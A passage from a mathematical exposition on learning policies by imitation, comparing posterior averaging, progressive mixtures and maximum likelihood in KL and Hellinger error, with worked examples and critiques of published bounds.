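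Probability enters when the trajectories are independent draws from the expert. Subtract the expert's own log loss from both sides and take expectations. The predictor $\hat P_i$ depends only on the first $i$ trajectories, and $o^{i+1}$ is new to it, so its expected excess log loss on $o^{i+1}$ is a KL divergence:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^\star}\|\hat P_i) \;\le\; \log|\Pi| + n\,\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^\star}\|P^{\pi}).$$

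We divide both sides by $n$. KL divergence is convex in its second argument, so the divergence to the average of the $\hat P_i$ is at most the average of the divergences. Choosing the $\pi$ that minimizes the right side completes the proof.

Barron (1987), in *Are Bayes Rules Consistent in Information?*, studied the posterior mean as an estimator of a density. Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence*, defined the average over sample sizes, gave the proof above, and used it to find the best possible rates for infinite classes. They credited Barron with the steps that use convexity and the chain rule. Yang (2000), in *Mixing Strategies for Density Estimation*, extended mixing to any countable collection of estimation procedures. *Ratio Covers* credits Olivier Catoni with discovering the argument independently.

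That paper also states a slightly sharper version, with $n+1$ in place of $n$, which includes the posterior after all $n$ trajectories in the average. The proof then tests this last predictor on one more trajectory, but that trajectory appears only inside an expectation, so the learner never has to collect it.

### Why log loss allows this

Log loss in base 2 is the number of bits needed to compress the data with an ideal code based on the predicted probabilities. A two-stage code first names one of a thousand policies, which takes ten bits, and then encodes the recordings with that policy's code. Yang and Barron point out that this code gives the same bound as the mixture. The ten bits are needed only once for the whole dataset, so they add 0.001 bits per trajectory when there are ten thousand trajectories.

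Learning theory has a more general name for the property. When a learner averages probabilities with weights $w$, its loss is exactly $-\log\sum_\pi w(\pi)\,e^{-\mathrm{loss}(\pi)}$. A loss function is *mixable*, a notion that *Ratio Covers* attributes to Vladimir Vovk, if for some $\eta > 0$ there is always a prediction with loss at most

$$-\frac1\eta\log\sum_\pi w(\pi)\,e^{-\eta\,\mathrm{loss}(\pi)}.$$

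With such predictions, the telescoping works as before, and the total excess is at most $\log|\Pi|/\eta$ for a sequence of any length. Log loss meets the condition with equality at $\eta = 1$, where the predictions are those of ordinary Bayesian averaging. For losses that are not mixable, such as absolute error, the worst-case excess grows like $\sqrt n$.

The standard argument for empirical risk minimisation, which does not use mixability, gives a much slower rate. Wang and Yang (2026), in *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training*, study behaviour cloning for robots and bound how far the average log loss of any of $K$ policies can differ from its expected value. The empirical minimiser's excess loss is then at most $2M\sqrt{\log(2K)/(2n)}$, where $e^{-M}$ is a lower limit on every action probability. For a thousand policies, ten thousand independent observations and a lower limit of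 0.01, the bound is 0.18, compared with 0.0007 for the progressive mixture. Part of the gap comes from the proof technique, since maximum likelihood also achieves a $1/n$ rate under the assumptions of the previous section.

### Unequal prior weights

If the learner starts from a prior $q$ instead of equal weights, $q(\pi)$ replaces $1/|\Pi|$ throughout the proof, and the bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^\star}\|\bar P) \;\le\; \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\Big\{\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^\star}\|P^{\pi}) + \frac1n\log\frac{1}{q(\pi)}\Big\}.$$

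In a class of a million policies, equal prior weights give each policy a penalty of $\log 10^6 \approx 13.8$ in the guarantee. A policy with prior weight 0.01 has a penalty of only 4.6. Using unequal weights weakens the guarantee when the expert is close only to policies with very small prior weight.

The bound can be tighter when several policies are close to the expert. Yang and Barron credit Barron with a version that uses the prior weight of a whole neighbourhood of policies instead of the weight of one. If the policies within KL divergence $\kappa$ of the expert have total prior weight $Q$, then the expected KL of the progressive mixture is at most $\kappa + \log(1/Q)/n$. This follows from keeping all the policies in the neighbourhood when bounding $M_n$ and applying Jensen's inequality to the logarithm of their average. If a hundred of the thousand policies lie within 0.0001 of the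 expert, the bound with ten thousand trajectories is 0.0003 instead of 0.0007. This version also covers continuous priors, which usually give zero weight to a single policy but positive weight to its neighbourhood.

### The final posterior is a different predictor

Someone applying Bayes' rule would normally use all the data and predict with $\hat P_n$. The theorem does not cover this predictor. Its proof bounds the sum of the KL divergences for $\hat P_0, \dots, \hat P_{n-1}$, and a bound on a sum does not show that the last term is as small as the average.

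For a particular expert, more data can make the posterior average worse in expectation. In the earlier example, the expert turns right at 1% of junctions, the only alternative is an always-left policy, the two policies have equal prior weights, and each trip has one junction. Before any data, the KL divergence from the expert to the average is 0.0019. Its expected value rises to 0.0022 at about 75 trips and then falls. It rises at first because data with only left turns shift weight to the always-left policy, and such data are common until there are enough trips to make a right turn likely.

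The expected KL does fall steadily if one also averages over experts drawn from the prior, because it then equals the information that one more trajectory would add about the expert's identity, and this shrinks as trajectories accumulate. With a uniform prior, the final posterior therefore satisfies the $\log|\Pi|/n$ bound on average over the experts in the class. For one specific expert, this implies only a bound $|\Pi|$ times as large. In the example with a thousand policies, that larger bound is 0.69, which is of little use.

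Xu and colleagues give a guarantee for a final posterior, but one step of their argument is invalid. They start from the fact that the final posterior's total log loss on the recorded trajectories is at most $\log|\Pi|$ above that of the best policy. They then treat the average excess log loss on the recordings as a KL divergence. This would be right for new actions, but it is wrong here because the recorded actions have already influenced the posterior's weights.

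The resulting lemma is stated without a probability qualifier, but it fails on some datasets. Suppose that driver A is the expert, each trip has one junction, and all four recorded trips turn right. The posterior then puts 97.5% of its weight on B, and the KL divergence from the expert is 0.184, which exceeds the lemma's bound of $(\log 2)/4 \approx 0.173$. Four right turns occur with probability only 1/625, so a version of the lemma that holds in expectation or with high probability may still be true, but it would need a different proof.

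In many problems the final posterior is still the better choice. The progressive mixture always includes the predictor formed before any data, so with equal prior weights on A and B it keeps a weight of at least $1/(2n)$ on the wrong driver. The final posterior's weight on the wrong driver typically shrinks exponentially with $n$. On unlucky datasets, the error of either average can be far above its expected value.

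### Averaging over episodes or over steps

To act according to the progressive mixture, the learner starts each episode by picking a number $i$ between 0 and $n-1$ at random and drawing a policy from the posterior after $i$ trajectories. It follows that policy for the whole episode. If the learner instead draws one policy and uses it for every episode, its KL divergence is that of the drawn policy. By convexity, the average of this divergence over possible draws is at least the divergence of the mixture, and it can be much larger. The expected score is the same under both procedures.

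The alternative is the per-step average, whose weights stay fixed during the episode. The two coincide when each step has its own rule and the prior treats the steps as independent. The posterior weight of $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_H)$ is then a product of weights for the individual rules, and the sum over policies factorises:

$$\sum_{\pi}\,\prod_{h=1}^{H} w(\pi_h)\,\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h) \;=\; \prod_{h=1}^{H}\,\sum_{\pi_h} w(\pi_h)\,\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h).$$

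The left side is the per-episode average and the right side is the per-step average, both without the environment's factors. The progressive mixture does not factorise, because an average of products is not a product. But a learner can form a separate progressive mixture at each step, and the chain rule gives these mixtures together the same bound, with $\log|\Pi| = H\log|\Pi_0|$.

When all steps share one rule, the two averages differ, sometimes by a large factor. In a more extreme version of the fog example, one trip in a thousand is foggy throughout, and each trip has 100 junctions. Two policies agree in clear weather, but at every junction in fog, one turns left with probability 0.99 and the other turns right with probability 0.99. With $n = 1000$ recorded trips, 37% of datasets contain no foggy trip, and in those datasets both policies keep a posterior weight of ½.

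On such a dataset, a learner that selects the wrong policy has a KL divergence of $\tfrac{1}{1000}\times 100\times 4.50 = 0.45$, where 4.50 is the divergence at a single foggy junction. The per-step average gives each turn a probability of ½, which contributes 0.637 per foggy junction, for a total divergence of 0.064. The per-episode average gives every trajectory at least half the probability the expert gives it. The log-probability it gives a whole foggy trip is therefore at most $\log 2$ below the expert's, and the KL divergence is at most $\log 2/1000 \approx 0.0007$.

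| KL divergence on a dataset without fog | 10 junctions | 100 junctions | 1,000 junctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong policy | 0.045 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| Per-step average | 0.0064 | 0.064 | 0.64 |
| Per-episode average | at most 0.0007 | at most 0.0007 | at most 0.0007 |

The same reasoning applies whenever the expert is in the class with posterior weight $w$. The per-episode average gives each trajectory at least $w$ times the expert's probability, so its KL is at most $\log(1/w)$. The per-step average can lose a factor of up to $w$ at each of the $H$ steps, so this argument only bounds its KL by $H\log(1/w)$.

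The theorem is therefore false for per-step averages over a shared class. The progressive mixture also weights the two policies equally on datasets without fog, so mixing per step with its weights gives an expected KL of at least $0.37\times0.064 \approx 0.023$. The theorem's bound for two policies and a thousand trajectories is 0.0007, more than thirty times smaller.

The per-step average that Xu and colleagues analyse also weights the policies equally when the data contain no fog, so the factor $H$ in their bound is unavoidable for that learner, even with a shared rule. Their lower bound does not apply to improper learners, although they describe linear growth in $H$ as intrinsic to learning in KL for shared classes. For a shared class, the progressive mixture has an estimation error of $\log|\Pi_0|/n$, with no factor of $H$, whether or not the class contains the expert.

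Fog occurs on one trip in a thousand, so all three learners in the table are within 0.001 of the expert in total variation, and therefore in average score. The large differences in KL still matter to someone who uses the probabilities themselves, for example to compress new recordings or to judge how likely a given trip is to be the expert's. In fog, the per-episode average makes nearly all its turns in one direction, which is the expert's direction half of the time. The per-step average makes about fifty turns each way, which neither policy would do.

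### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A learner can also run the per-episode average without drawing a policy. It mixes action probabilities at each step, but updates the weights during the episode:

$$w^{(h)}(\pi) \;\propto\; w(\pi)\,\prod_{k<h}\pi_k(a_k\mid s_k).$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_{h-1}$ are the learner's own actions, which the formula treats as if the expert had taken them. In fog, the first turn is left or right with equal probability. After a left turn, the left-turning policy has weight 0.99, so the next turn is left with probability $0.99^2 + 0.01^2 = 0.980$. After two left turns the weight is 0.9999, and from then on the learner behaves almost exactly like that policy.

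This procedure produces the same distribution over trips as drawing a policy at the start, because both assign a trip the probability $\sum_\pi w(\pi)P^\pi(o)$. Updating the weights during a trip keeps the learner's later actions consistent with its earlier ones, as the expert's are. These weights need not represent beliefs about the expert, so the update is not a mistake, even though a left turn that the learner chose at random is no evidence about what the expert does in fog. At the start of the next trip, the learner returns to equal weights.

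Updating on one's own actions misleads when the expert acted on information that the recordings omit. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The recordings show only which box the expert opened and what was inside, so in the data each box is opened half the time, and the opened box always contains the prize. A learner that imitates the data picks a box at random. If it then updates on its choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain that this box contains the prize, but half the time it finds the frog.

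In the box example, unlike the fog example, the hidden fact affects the outcome as well as the action. The setting of the first section excludes this because the next state depends only on the recorded state and action. In the box example, the learner matches the expert's recorded action probabilities perfectly but gets the prize only half as often as the expert.

The proposed correction treats the learner's own actions as *interventions*, a term from the theory of causation for actions set from outside the model. The learner then updates its beliefs about the hidden fact from what happens after an action, but not from the action itself. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate the difference with five slot machines. The best one pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator does not know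 which is best.

Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and loses. The loss divides the odds that machine 3 is best, relative to any alternative, by three. But the expert would choose machine 3 six times as often if it were the best, so an imitator that counts its own choice as evidence also multiplies those odds by six. The odds therefore double after a loss, which explains why this imitator gets stuck. Ortega and colleagues print three runs of twenty rounds, which only illustrate the effect. This imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of them, while the imitator that ignored its own choices moved towards the best machine in all three.

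The same thing can happen with text. People who write that cheeseburgers are on the menu have usually seen the menu. A language model that generates this sentence without access to the menu may then continue as though the sentence were evidence that cheeseburgers are on it.

Neither conditioning on one's own actions nor treating them as interventions is right for every problem. In the fog example, treating every turn as an intervention leaves the weights at ½ throughout the trip, because nothing else distinguishes the policies. This produces the per-step average, which has the larger KL. Ortega and colleagues conclude that conditioning on one's own actions does no harm when no hidden factor links actions to outcomes, and little harm when there is such a factor but the observations largely reveal it.

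More recordings of the same kind do not solve the problem of hidden information. Wang and Yang show that if the learner's input omits something the expert used, the learner's KL divergence from the expert's action probabilities given everything the expert saw is at least the information about the action that the omission removed. For the two boxes this minimum is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and neither a larger policy class nor a different way of averaging can reduce it.

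## If the expert is outside the class, how do the two learners compare in log loss?

Suppose the delivery driver turns left at 65% of junctions, while the class still contains only policy A (80%) and policy B (50%). On trips of fifty junctions, the KL divergence from the driver's policy is 3.0 for A and 2.3 for B, and recording more trips doesn't change either number. Let $K_{\min}$ be the smallest KL divergence from the expert to any policy in the class, here 2.3.

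Xu and colleagues bound how far either learner can end up above $K_{\min}$. Under the log-ratio bound $G$, maximum likelihood and the posterior average each satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^\star}\|P^{\hat\pi}) \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\,K_{\min} + C\,\frac{(HG+1)\log(H|\Pi_0|/\delta)}{\varepsilon n}$$

for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Here $C$ is an unspecified constant and $\Pi_0$ is the set of rules available at a single step. This version is for classes with a separate rule at each step. If all steps share one rule, the $H$ inside the logarithm disappears.

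$\varepsilon$ appears only in the analysis, so the learner never has to choose it. A small value keeps the factor on $K_{\min}$ close to 1 but increases the estimation error. If $R$ is the estimation error at $\varepsilon = 1$, the best choice is $\varepsilon = \sqrt{R/K_{\min}}$ (once $R$ is below $K_{\min}$), and the bound becomes $K_{\min} + 2\sqrt{K_{\min}R}$. Since $R$ shrinks like $1/n$, the bound on the gap to the best policy shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$. When the expert is in the class, $K_{\min} = 0$ and the rate is $1/n$ again.

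### Why long episodes do not multiply the approximation error

The factor $1+\varepsilon$ does not depend on $H$ because, by the chain rule in the first section, the KL divergence over a trajectory is exactly the sum of the errors at each step. When each step has its own rule, the learner can minimise each error separately, so $K_{\min}$ is the sum of the smallest errors at each step. A learner within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the best rule at every step is therefore within the same factor over the whole trajectory. Squared Hellinger distance is not an exact sum of per-step errors, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under this measure, the approximation factor of any next-token-type objective must grow at least in proportion to $H$.

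*Large Language Models* (2026) notes a further benefit for text models. No next-token error can exceed the KL divergence over the whole sequence, because these errors are never negative.

The error can depend on $H$ even when the factor does not. Policy B's error is 0.046 per junction, so $K_{\min}$ is 2.3 for fifty junctions and 23 for five hundred.

### A proof for both learners

For a finite class whose policies may share rules across steps in any way, a short argument gives the theorem with an explicit constant. It works with whole trajectories. Let

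$$Y_\pi(o) = \log\frac{P^{\pi^\star}(o)}{P^{\pi}(o)}$$

be the excess log loss of $\pi$ on a trajectory drawn from the expert. Its mean is the KL divergence of $\pi$, written $K(\pi)$ below. The log-ratio bound ensures that $Y_\pi \le HG$. The mean of $e^{-Y_\pi}$ is at most 1, because it equals the total probability that $\pi$ gives to trajectories the expert can produce.

These two facts limit the fluctuations of $Y_\pi$. Every number $y \le HG$ satisfies $y^2 \le (2+HG)(e^{-y}-1+y)$, and averaging both sides gives

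$$\mathbb{E}\,Y_\pi^2 \;\le\; (2+HG)\,K(\pi).$$

So a policy close to the expert has a log loss that rarely strays far from the expert's own.

Let $\bar Y_\pi$ be the average of $Y_\pi$ over the $n$ recordings. Bernstein's inequality limits how far such an average can be from its mean, using the second moment and a smaller term for extreme values. (Large negative values of $Y_\pi$ do no harm, because the bound on the mean of $e^{-Y_\pi}$ makes them exponentially rare.) With a union bound over the class and $L = \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)$, every policy satisfies at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

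$$|\bar Y_\pi - K(\pi)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2(2+HG)\,K(\pi)\,L}{n}} + \frac{(1+HG)\,L}{n} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{3}K(\pi) + r, \qquad r = \frac{5(2+HG)L}{2\varepsilon n}.$$

The second inequality splits the square root of a product into a small multiple of one factor and a large multiple of the other.

Maximum likelihood picks the policy with the smallest $\bar Y_\pi$, since the expert's own log loss is the same in every comparison. Let $\bar\pi$ be the policy that attains $K_{\min}$. Then

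$$\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\Big)K(\hat\pi) - r \;\le\; \bar Y_{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \bar Y_{\bar\pi} \;\le\; \Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\Big)K_{\min} + r,$$

and solving for $K(\hat\pi)$ gives at most $(1+\varepsilon)K_{\min} + 3r$.

For the posterior with equal prior weights, $w(\pi) = e^{-n\bar Y_\pi}/(|\Pi| Z)$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{-n\bar Y_\pi}$ over the class. Taking logarithms and averaging over $w$ shows that

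$$\sum_\pi w(\pi)\,\bar Y_\pi \;\le\; -\frac1n\log Z \;\le\; \bar Y_{\bar\pi} + \frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

A policy drawn from the posterior therefore has, on average over the draw, nearly as small a loss on the recordings as $\bar\pi$. The steps used for maximum likelihood then bound $\sum_\pi w(\pi)K(\pi)$, with an extra term of at most $1.5\log|\Pi|/n$. Finally, the KL divergence from the expert to a mixture is at most the average of the divergences to its members. Both learners thus satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

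$$\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^\star}\|P^{\hat\pi}) \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)K_{\min} + \frac{9\,(2+HG)\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{\varepsilon n}.$$

This argument applies to the final posterior, unlike the progressive-mixture theorem, and does not rely on the invalid lemma in Xu and colleagues' own proof. It also applies to both ways of using the weights to choose actions, because its last step holds for whole trajectories and for the action probabilities in each state.

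For separate rules, applying the same argument to each step with failure probability $\delta/H$ and summing over the steps gives an estimation error of $9H(2+G)\log(2H|\Pi_0|/\delta)/(\varepsilon n)$. The printed theorem has $HG+1$ in place of $H(2+G)$. The two factors are of the same order unless $G$ is small, in which case the printed one is too small, as one of the lower bounds below shows.

The last step of the proof replaces the divergence of the mixture with the mean divergence of its members, which leaves out any benefit of hedging across policies. A theorem proved this way can show that the posterior average is about as good as maximum likelihood, but not that it is better.

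### What the progressive mixture adds

The progressive mixture's bound from the previous section, $K_{\min} + \log|\Pi|/n$, has a factor of exactly 1 on $K_{\min}$ and contains neither $H$ nor $G$. But it holds only in expectation, and the usual conversion to a high-probability bound, by Markov's inequality, is very loose when $K_{\min}$ is positive. Markov's inequality requires a nonnegative quantity, and the excess over $K_{\min}$ can be negative because a mixture can have a smaller divergence than every policy in the class. The inequality therefore has to be applied to the whole divergence, which multiplies $K_{\min}$ by 20 at 95% confidence.

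Bernstein's inequality does better here too. Each recording is new to the posterior predictor formed just before it, so a version of the inequality for sequences gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^{\pi^\star}\|\bar P) \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)K_{\min} + \frac{2\log|\Pi|}{n} + \frac{6(2+HG)\log(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon n}.$$

The argument involves only one sequence of predictors and one policy, $\bar\pi$, so it needs no union bound over the class. As a result, $HG$ multiplies only the confidence term and no longer the size of the class.

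The table below shows the three bounds for a thousand policies, 100 actions per episode, $W = 10$ and $K_{\min} = 5$, with the best $\varepsilon$ in each case.

| Trajectories | Either learner, 95% confidence | Progressive mixture, 95% confidence | Progressive mixture, in expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 11.7 | 8.2 | 5.001 |
| 100,000 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.000 |

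The first two columns differ partly because of the constants in the proofs. The last column differs from them partly in the type of guarantee, because its bound holds only in expectation.

For maximum likelihood, the slow $1/\sqrt n$ rate comes from gaps in the class. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a fact about convex classes that explains this. Suppose that mixing the trajectory distributions of any two policies gives the distribution of another policy in the class. Then every $\pi$ in the class satisfies

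$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim P^{\pi^\star}}\!\left[\frac{P^{\pi}(o)}{P^{\bar\pi}(o)}\right] \le 1,$$

because otherwise mixing a little of $\pi$ into $\bar\pi$ would reduce the expected log loss, and $\bar\pi$ would not be the best policy. One can now repeat the proof with $\bar\pi$ in the expert's place. The fluctuations then scale with the excess $K(\pi) - K_{\min}$ instead of with $K(\pi)$, provided that the ratios between members of the class are bounded. They vanish as the learner approaches the best policy, so the factor on $K_{\min}$ becomes 1 and the gap shrinks like $1/n$, with the size of a finite approximation of the class in place of $|\Pi|$.

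A class of two drivers is not convex. For the driver who turns left 65% of the time, B is the best policy in the class, and the average of $P^{A}/P^{B}$ at one junction is $0.65\times1.6 + 0.35\times0.4 = 1.18$. Xu and colleagues prove that, for some classes like this one, no learner that must return a member of the class can achieve both a factor of 1 and a $1/n$ remainder with high probability.

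### How much growth with the horizon is unavoidable?

All the high-probability bounds above contain a factor of $H$. For separate rules, Xu and colleagues show that a factor of this kind is necessary. In their construction, each candidate rule makes half of the possible actions slightly more likely than the other half, and any two candidates agree on exactly half of the actions. This tilt is so small that $n$ recordings contain only a few percent of the information needed to identify the right candidate. Fano's inequality, which bounds the error of identifying one of many candidates from limited information, then implies that any selection rule errs on average at half of the steps or more. Each error contributes about the square of the tilt, for a total of $HG^2\log|\Pi_0|/(64n)$.

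The factor $G^2$ appears only because the tilt in the proof is chosen proportional to $G$. Without that choice, the same argument gives a lower bound of $H\log|\Pi_0|/(64n)$ as soon as $n$ is at least $\log|\Pi_0|/(4G^2)$. This bound rules out the printed factor $HG+1$, because with $G = 1/H$ and enough recordings, the printed estimation error would be of order $\log(H|\Pi_0|/\delta)/n$, far below what any learner can achieve when episodes are long.

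Their theorem covers only learners that return a member of the class, but this restriction doesn't matter when each step has a separate rule. Any distribution over actions, in the class or not, can be within half the candidates' Hellinger distance of at most one candidate. A learner that outputs a mixture can therefore be turned into a selection rule by taking the nearest candidate. It must make the same errors, though each is somewhat smaller. So with separate rules, the error grows in proportion to $H$ for every learner, including the progressive mixture, whose bound contains $\log|\Pi| = H\log|\Pi_0|$.

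When every step shares one rule, $\log|\Pi|$ does not grow with $H$, and the case for linear growth is much weaker. Xu and colleagues argue that having to use one rule throughout can only make the learner's task harder when an expert outside the class may change rules from step to step. The KL divergence in that example does grow with $H$, but nearly all of it is $K_{\min}$, because even the best shared rule is wrong at most steps. The example shows that a single rule approximates such an expert badly, but it doesn't show how much more the learner loses beyond that approximation error.

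Better evidence comes from the fog example, in which the expert is in the class and the error of a learner that picks one policy still grows with $H$. Chen and colleagues use a similar example, but their class also contains compromises between the two extremes. Prompts are of two kinds, and the rare kind has probability $1/(2n)$. After a common prompt, every policy produces $H$ fair coin flips. After a rare one, the policy with parameter $\theta$ gives heads the probability $e^\theta/(e^\theta+e^{-\theta})$ at each flip, where $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1. At least half of the time, the recordings contain no rare prompt. The safest single choice is $\theta = 0$, but its KL divergence is still $0.16H/n$ if the expert's $\theta$ is 1 or −1. So any learner that returns a member of this class has an error of at least $0.16H/n$ with probability at least 25%, for one of the two experts. (The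 published statement has $H/4n$, which is larger than the example supports.)

As in the fog example, averaging avoids this growth only if it applies to whole episodes. With equal weight on $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = -1$, the per-episode average has a KL divergence of at most $\log 2/(2n) \approx 0.35/n$ for every $H$. The per-step average flips a fair coin at each step, like the policy with $\theta = 0$, so it has the same error of $0.16H/n$.

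Linear growth also appears when neural networks learn from such data. Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a path-finding expert on layered graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers, using 512,000 examples. The KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to the number of graph layers. The growth came from one kind of graph, which made up 5% of the data. In these graphs, half of the layers had two ways forward, and the expert chose between them by a rule too hard for the network to learn.

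That rule depends on one hidden bit per graph, which records whether a certain sum over the graph is even or odd. Guessing each choice separately adds $\log 2$ to the log loss every time, or $0.05\times12\times\log 2 \approx 0.42$ on average for the largest graphs. A predictor that averaged over the two possible bits and updated on the path so far would incur a loss of $\log 2$ only once per graph, or 0.035 on average, whatever the number of layers.

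Chen and colleagues also analyse an improper learner that adapts within an episode in a similar way. It fits a linear softmax model with a gradient step after every token. When it generates text, it continues these steps on the tokens it produces, then resets its parameters before the next prompt. The bound on its KL divergence, averaged over training, depends on $H$ only through a measure of how much the tokens vary given their context, which can grow with $H$ in the worst case. In the coin-flip example the bound is of order $\sqrt H/n$, which for large $H$ is already better than any learner restricted to the class can achieve.

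### The claimed $H^2$ barrier

*Coupled* classes allow some combinations of rules across steps but not others, so they fall between separate rules and one shared rule. For these classes, Xu and colleagues claim that learners returning a member of the class can have an error of order $H^2G^2\log|\Pi|/n$, for any horizon and any $G$ up to 1.

Their proof scales up the tilt of the previous construction by a factor of $H$ and applies Fano's inequality to whole trajectories. This yields an error probability of at least

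$$1 - \frac{H^2G^2}{32} - \frac{\log 2}{\log|\Pi|},$$

which they then take to be at least ½. That requires $HG$ to be below 4. For larger values the expression soon becomes negative, and the inequality gives no information. Within the range where the proof works, $H^2G^2$ is below 16, so the result amounts to a constant times $\log|\Pi|/n$ and shows no growth with long horizons.

The claim is false for large $HG$. The log-ratio bound limits the KL divergence of every policy in the class to $HG$. The theorem is supposed to hold once $n$ reaches $c_0\log|\Pi|$ recordings, for some constant $c_0$. At that $n$, the claimed error is a constant times $H^2G^2$, which exceeds $HG$ once $HG$ is large enough. The claim also contradicts the upper bound for maximum likelihood, whose estimation error is of order $(2+HG)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ for any finite class, coupled or not. Chen and colleagues state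 a bound of the same form and use their coin-flip example to show that its linear factor can be necessary.

The $H^2$ barrier was originally claimed more broadly. In an abstract for a NeurIPS workshop, *Autoregressive Learning under Joint KL Analysis*, Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2025) claimed that any proper learner, including maximum likelihood, suffers an error of order $H^2$, while their posterior average achieves order $H$. That would have been a strong reason to prefer averaging for long episodes. The 2026 paper proves order $H$ for both learners, both with separate rules and with one shared rule, and keeps the $H^2$ claim only for coupled classes. Without that claim, their results show no statistical advantage of the posterior over maximum likelihood.

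### Learning each step separately

For coupled classes, Xu and colleagues recommend ignoring the coupling. The learner collects all rules used at any step into one set $\Pi_0$, then learns a rule for each step separately, by maximum likelihood or by averaging. They call this lifting the policy space. The enlarged class contains every combination of rules, so its best policy is at least as close to the expert as the original class's best policy.

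Enlarging the class helps most when the expert does change rules. Suppose a driver follows A at odd junctions and B at even ones, on trips of fifty junctions. The best single rule is B, with a KL divergence of 4.8 that more data cannot reduce. The enlarged class contains the driver's policy. Separate progressive mixtures at each junction have an expected error of at most $50\log 2/n \approx 35/n$. The bound for the progressive mixture over the two shared policies is $4.8 + 0.7/n$. From the eighth trip on, the bound for the enlarged class is smaller.

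If the driver follows A throughout, enlarging the class only does harm. The bounds are then $35/n$ and $0.7/n$, a factor of fifty.

Xu and colleagues put the statistical gain from enlarging a coupled class at a factor between $H$ and $H^2$, up to logarithms, but that figure rests on the false barrier. A coupled class with more realistic structure shows how the comparison comes out without it. Suppose there are a thousand rules and the expert may switch from one to another at most once in an episode of 100 actions. This class has about $10^8$ members. With ten thousand trajectories, $W = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the expert in the class, the bounds are:

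| | coupled class | separate rule at each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum likelihood, 95% confidence | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| Progressive mixture, in expectation | 0.0018 | 0.069 |

Both learners have a better guarantee on the coupled class than on the enlarged class. The enlarged class is easier to search, because the learner can compare a thousand rules at each of 100 steps instead of comparing $10^8$ combinations. This is a good reason to learn the steps separately when the coupling is complicated, but doing so makes the progressive mixture's bound almost forty times as large.

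## If the expert is outside the class, how far can their behaviour drift from the expert's?

With enough data, both learners end up near the policy in $\Pi$ with the smallest KL divergence from the expert, but another policy in $\Pi$ may behave much more like the expert. Measured in squared Hellinger distance, the learners' error can exceed that of the best policy in $\Pi$ by a factor proportional to the horizon $H$.

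### Two policies that log loss ranks badly

Rohatgi and colleagues prove this with a class of only two policies. As a numerical example of their construction, suppose that every trip has a hundred junctions. One trip in a thousand is a detour, and another 23% of trips take place at night. The driver turns right at every junction on detours and left at every junction on all other trips.

Policy D copies the driver except on detours, where it turns right with probability only 0.1 at each junction. Policy N copies the driver except at night, where it gets the first turn wrong with probability 0.2.

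| | Policy D (errs on detours) | Policy N (errs at night) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TV | 0.001 | 0.046 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0020 | 0.049 |
| KL | 0.230 | 0.051 |

D departs from the driver's route on one trip in a thousand and N on almost one in twenty, yet N has the smaller KL divergence. A detour adds $100\log 10 \approx 230$ to the log loss of D, because D gives each of its hundred right turns probability 0.1. That is about as much as a thousand night trips add to the log loss of N, at $\log 1.25 \approx 0.22$ each. With ten thousand recorded trips, of which about ten are detours, maximum likelihood picks N with probability 99.7%.

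In the general version, detours have probability $\epsilon$ and night trips have probability $\epsilon H\log W$, where $W$ is the limit on the ratio of the expert's action probabilities to the policy's. The squared Hellinger distance of N is then about $0.1\,H\log W$ times that of D. This factor arises because a detour can add as much as $H\log W$ to D's log loss but at most 2 to its squared Hellinger distance, however long the trip is. If D never turned right on detours, maximum likelihood would reject it after a single recorded detour, however badly N behaved. Maximum likelihood therefore has no finite approximation factor unless $W$ is finite.

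Averaging does not help here. The log posterior odds of N against D grow by 0.18 per trip on average, so the final posterior concentrates on N too, and a lower learning rate only slows this down. The progressive mixture includes some predictors, formed before the first detour, that favour D, but their share shrinks as $n$ grows.

A good mixture of the two policies draws D for 98% of trips and N for 2%. Its KL divergence is 0.005, a tenth of N's, and its total variation distance is 0.002. Posterior averaging does not produce this mixture because the posterior weights depend on how well each policy predicts alone.

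### Upper bounds for both learners

The log-ratio bound limits the damage. Let $R_n(\pi)$ again be the likelihood of $\pi$ on the recordings divided by the expert's. The proof for an expert inside the class showed that $\mathbb{E}\sqrt{R_n(\pi)}$ is at most $\exp(-\tfrac n2\mathrm{Hel}^2(P^\pi,P^{\pi^\star}))$, and that step never used the assumption that the expert is in $\Pi$. Summing over the class and applying Jensen's inequality gives

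$$\mathbb{E}\,\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\Big\{\tfrac12\log R_n(\pi) + \tfrac n2\,\mathrm{Hel}^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^\star})\Big\} \;\le\; \log|\Pi|.$$

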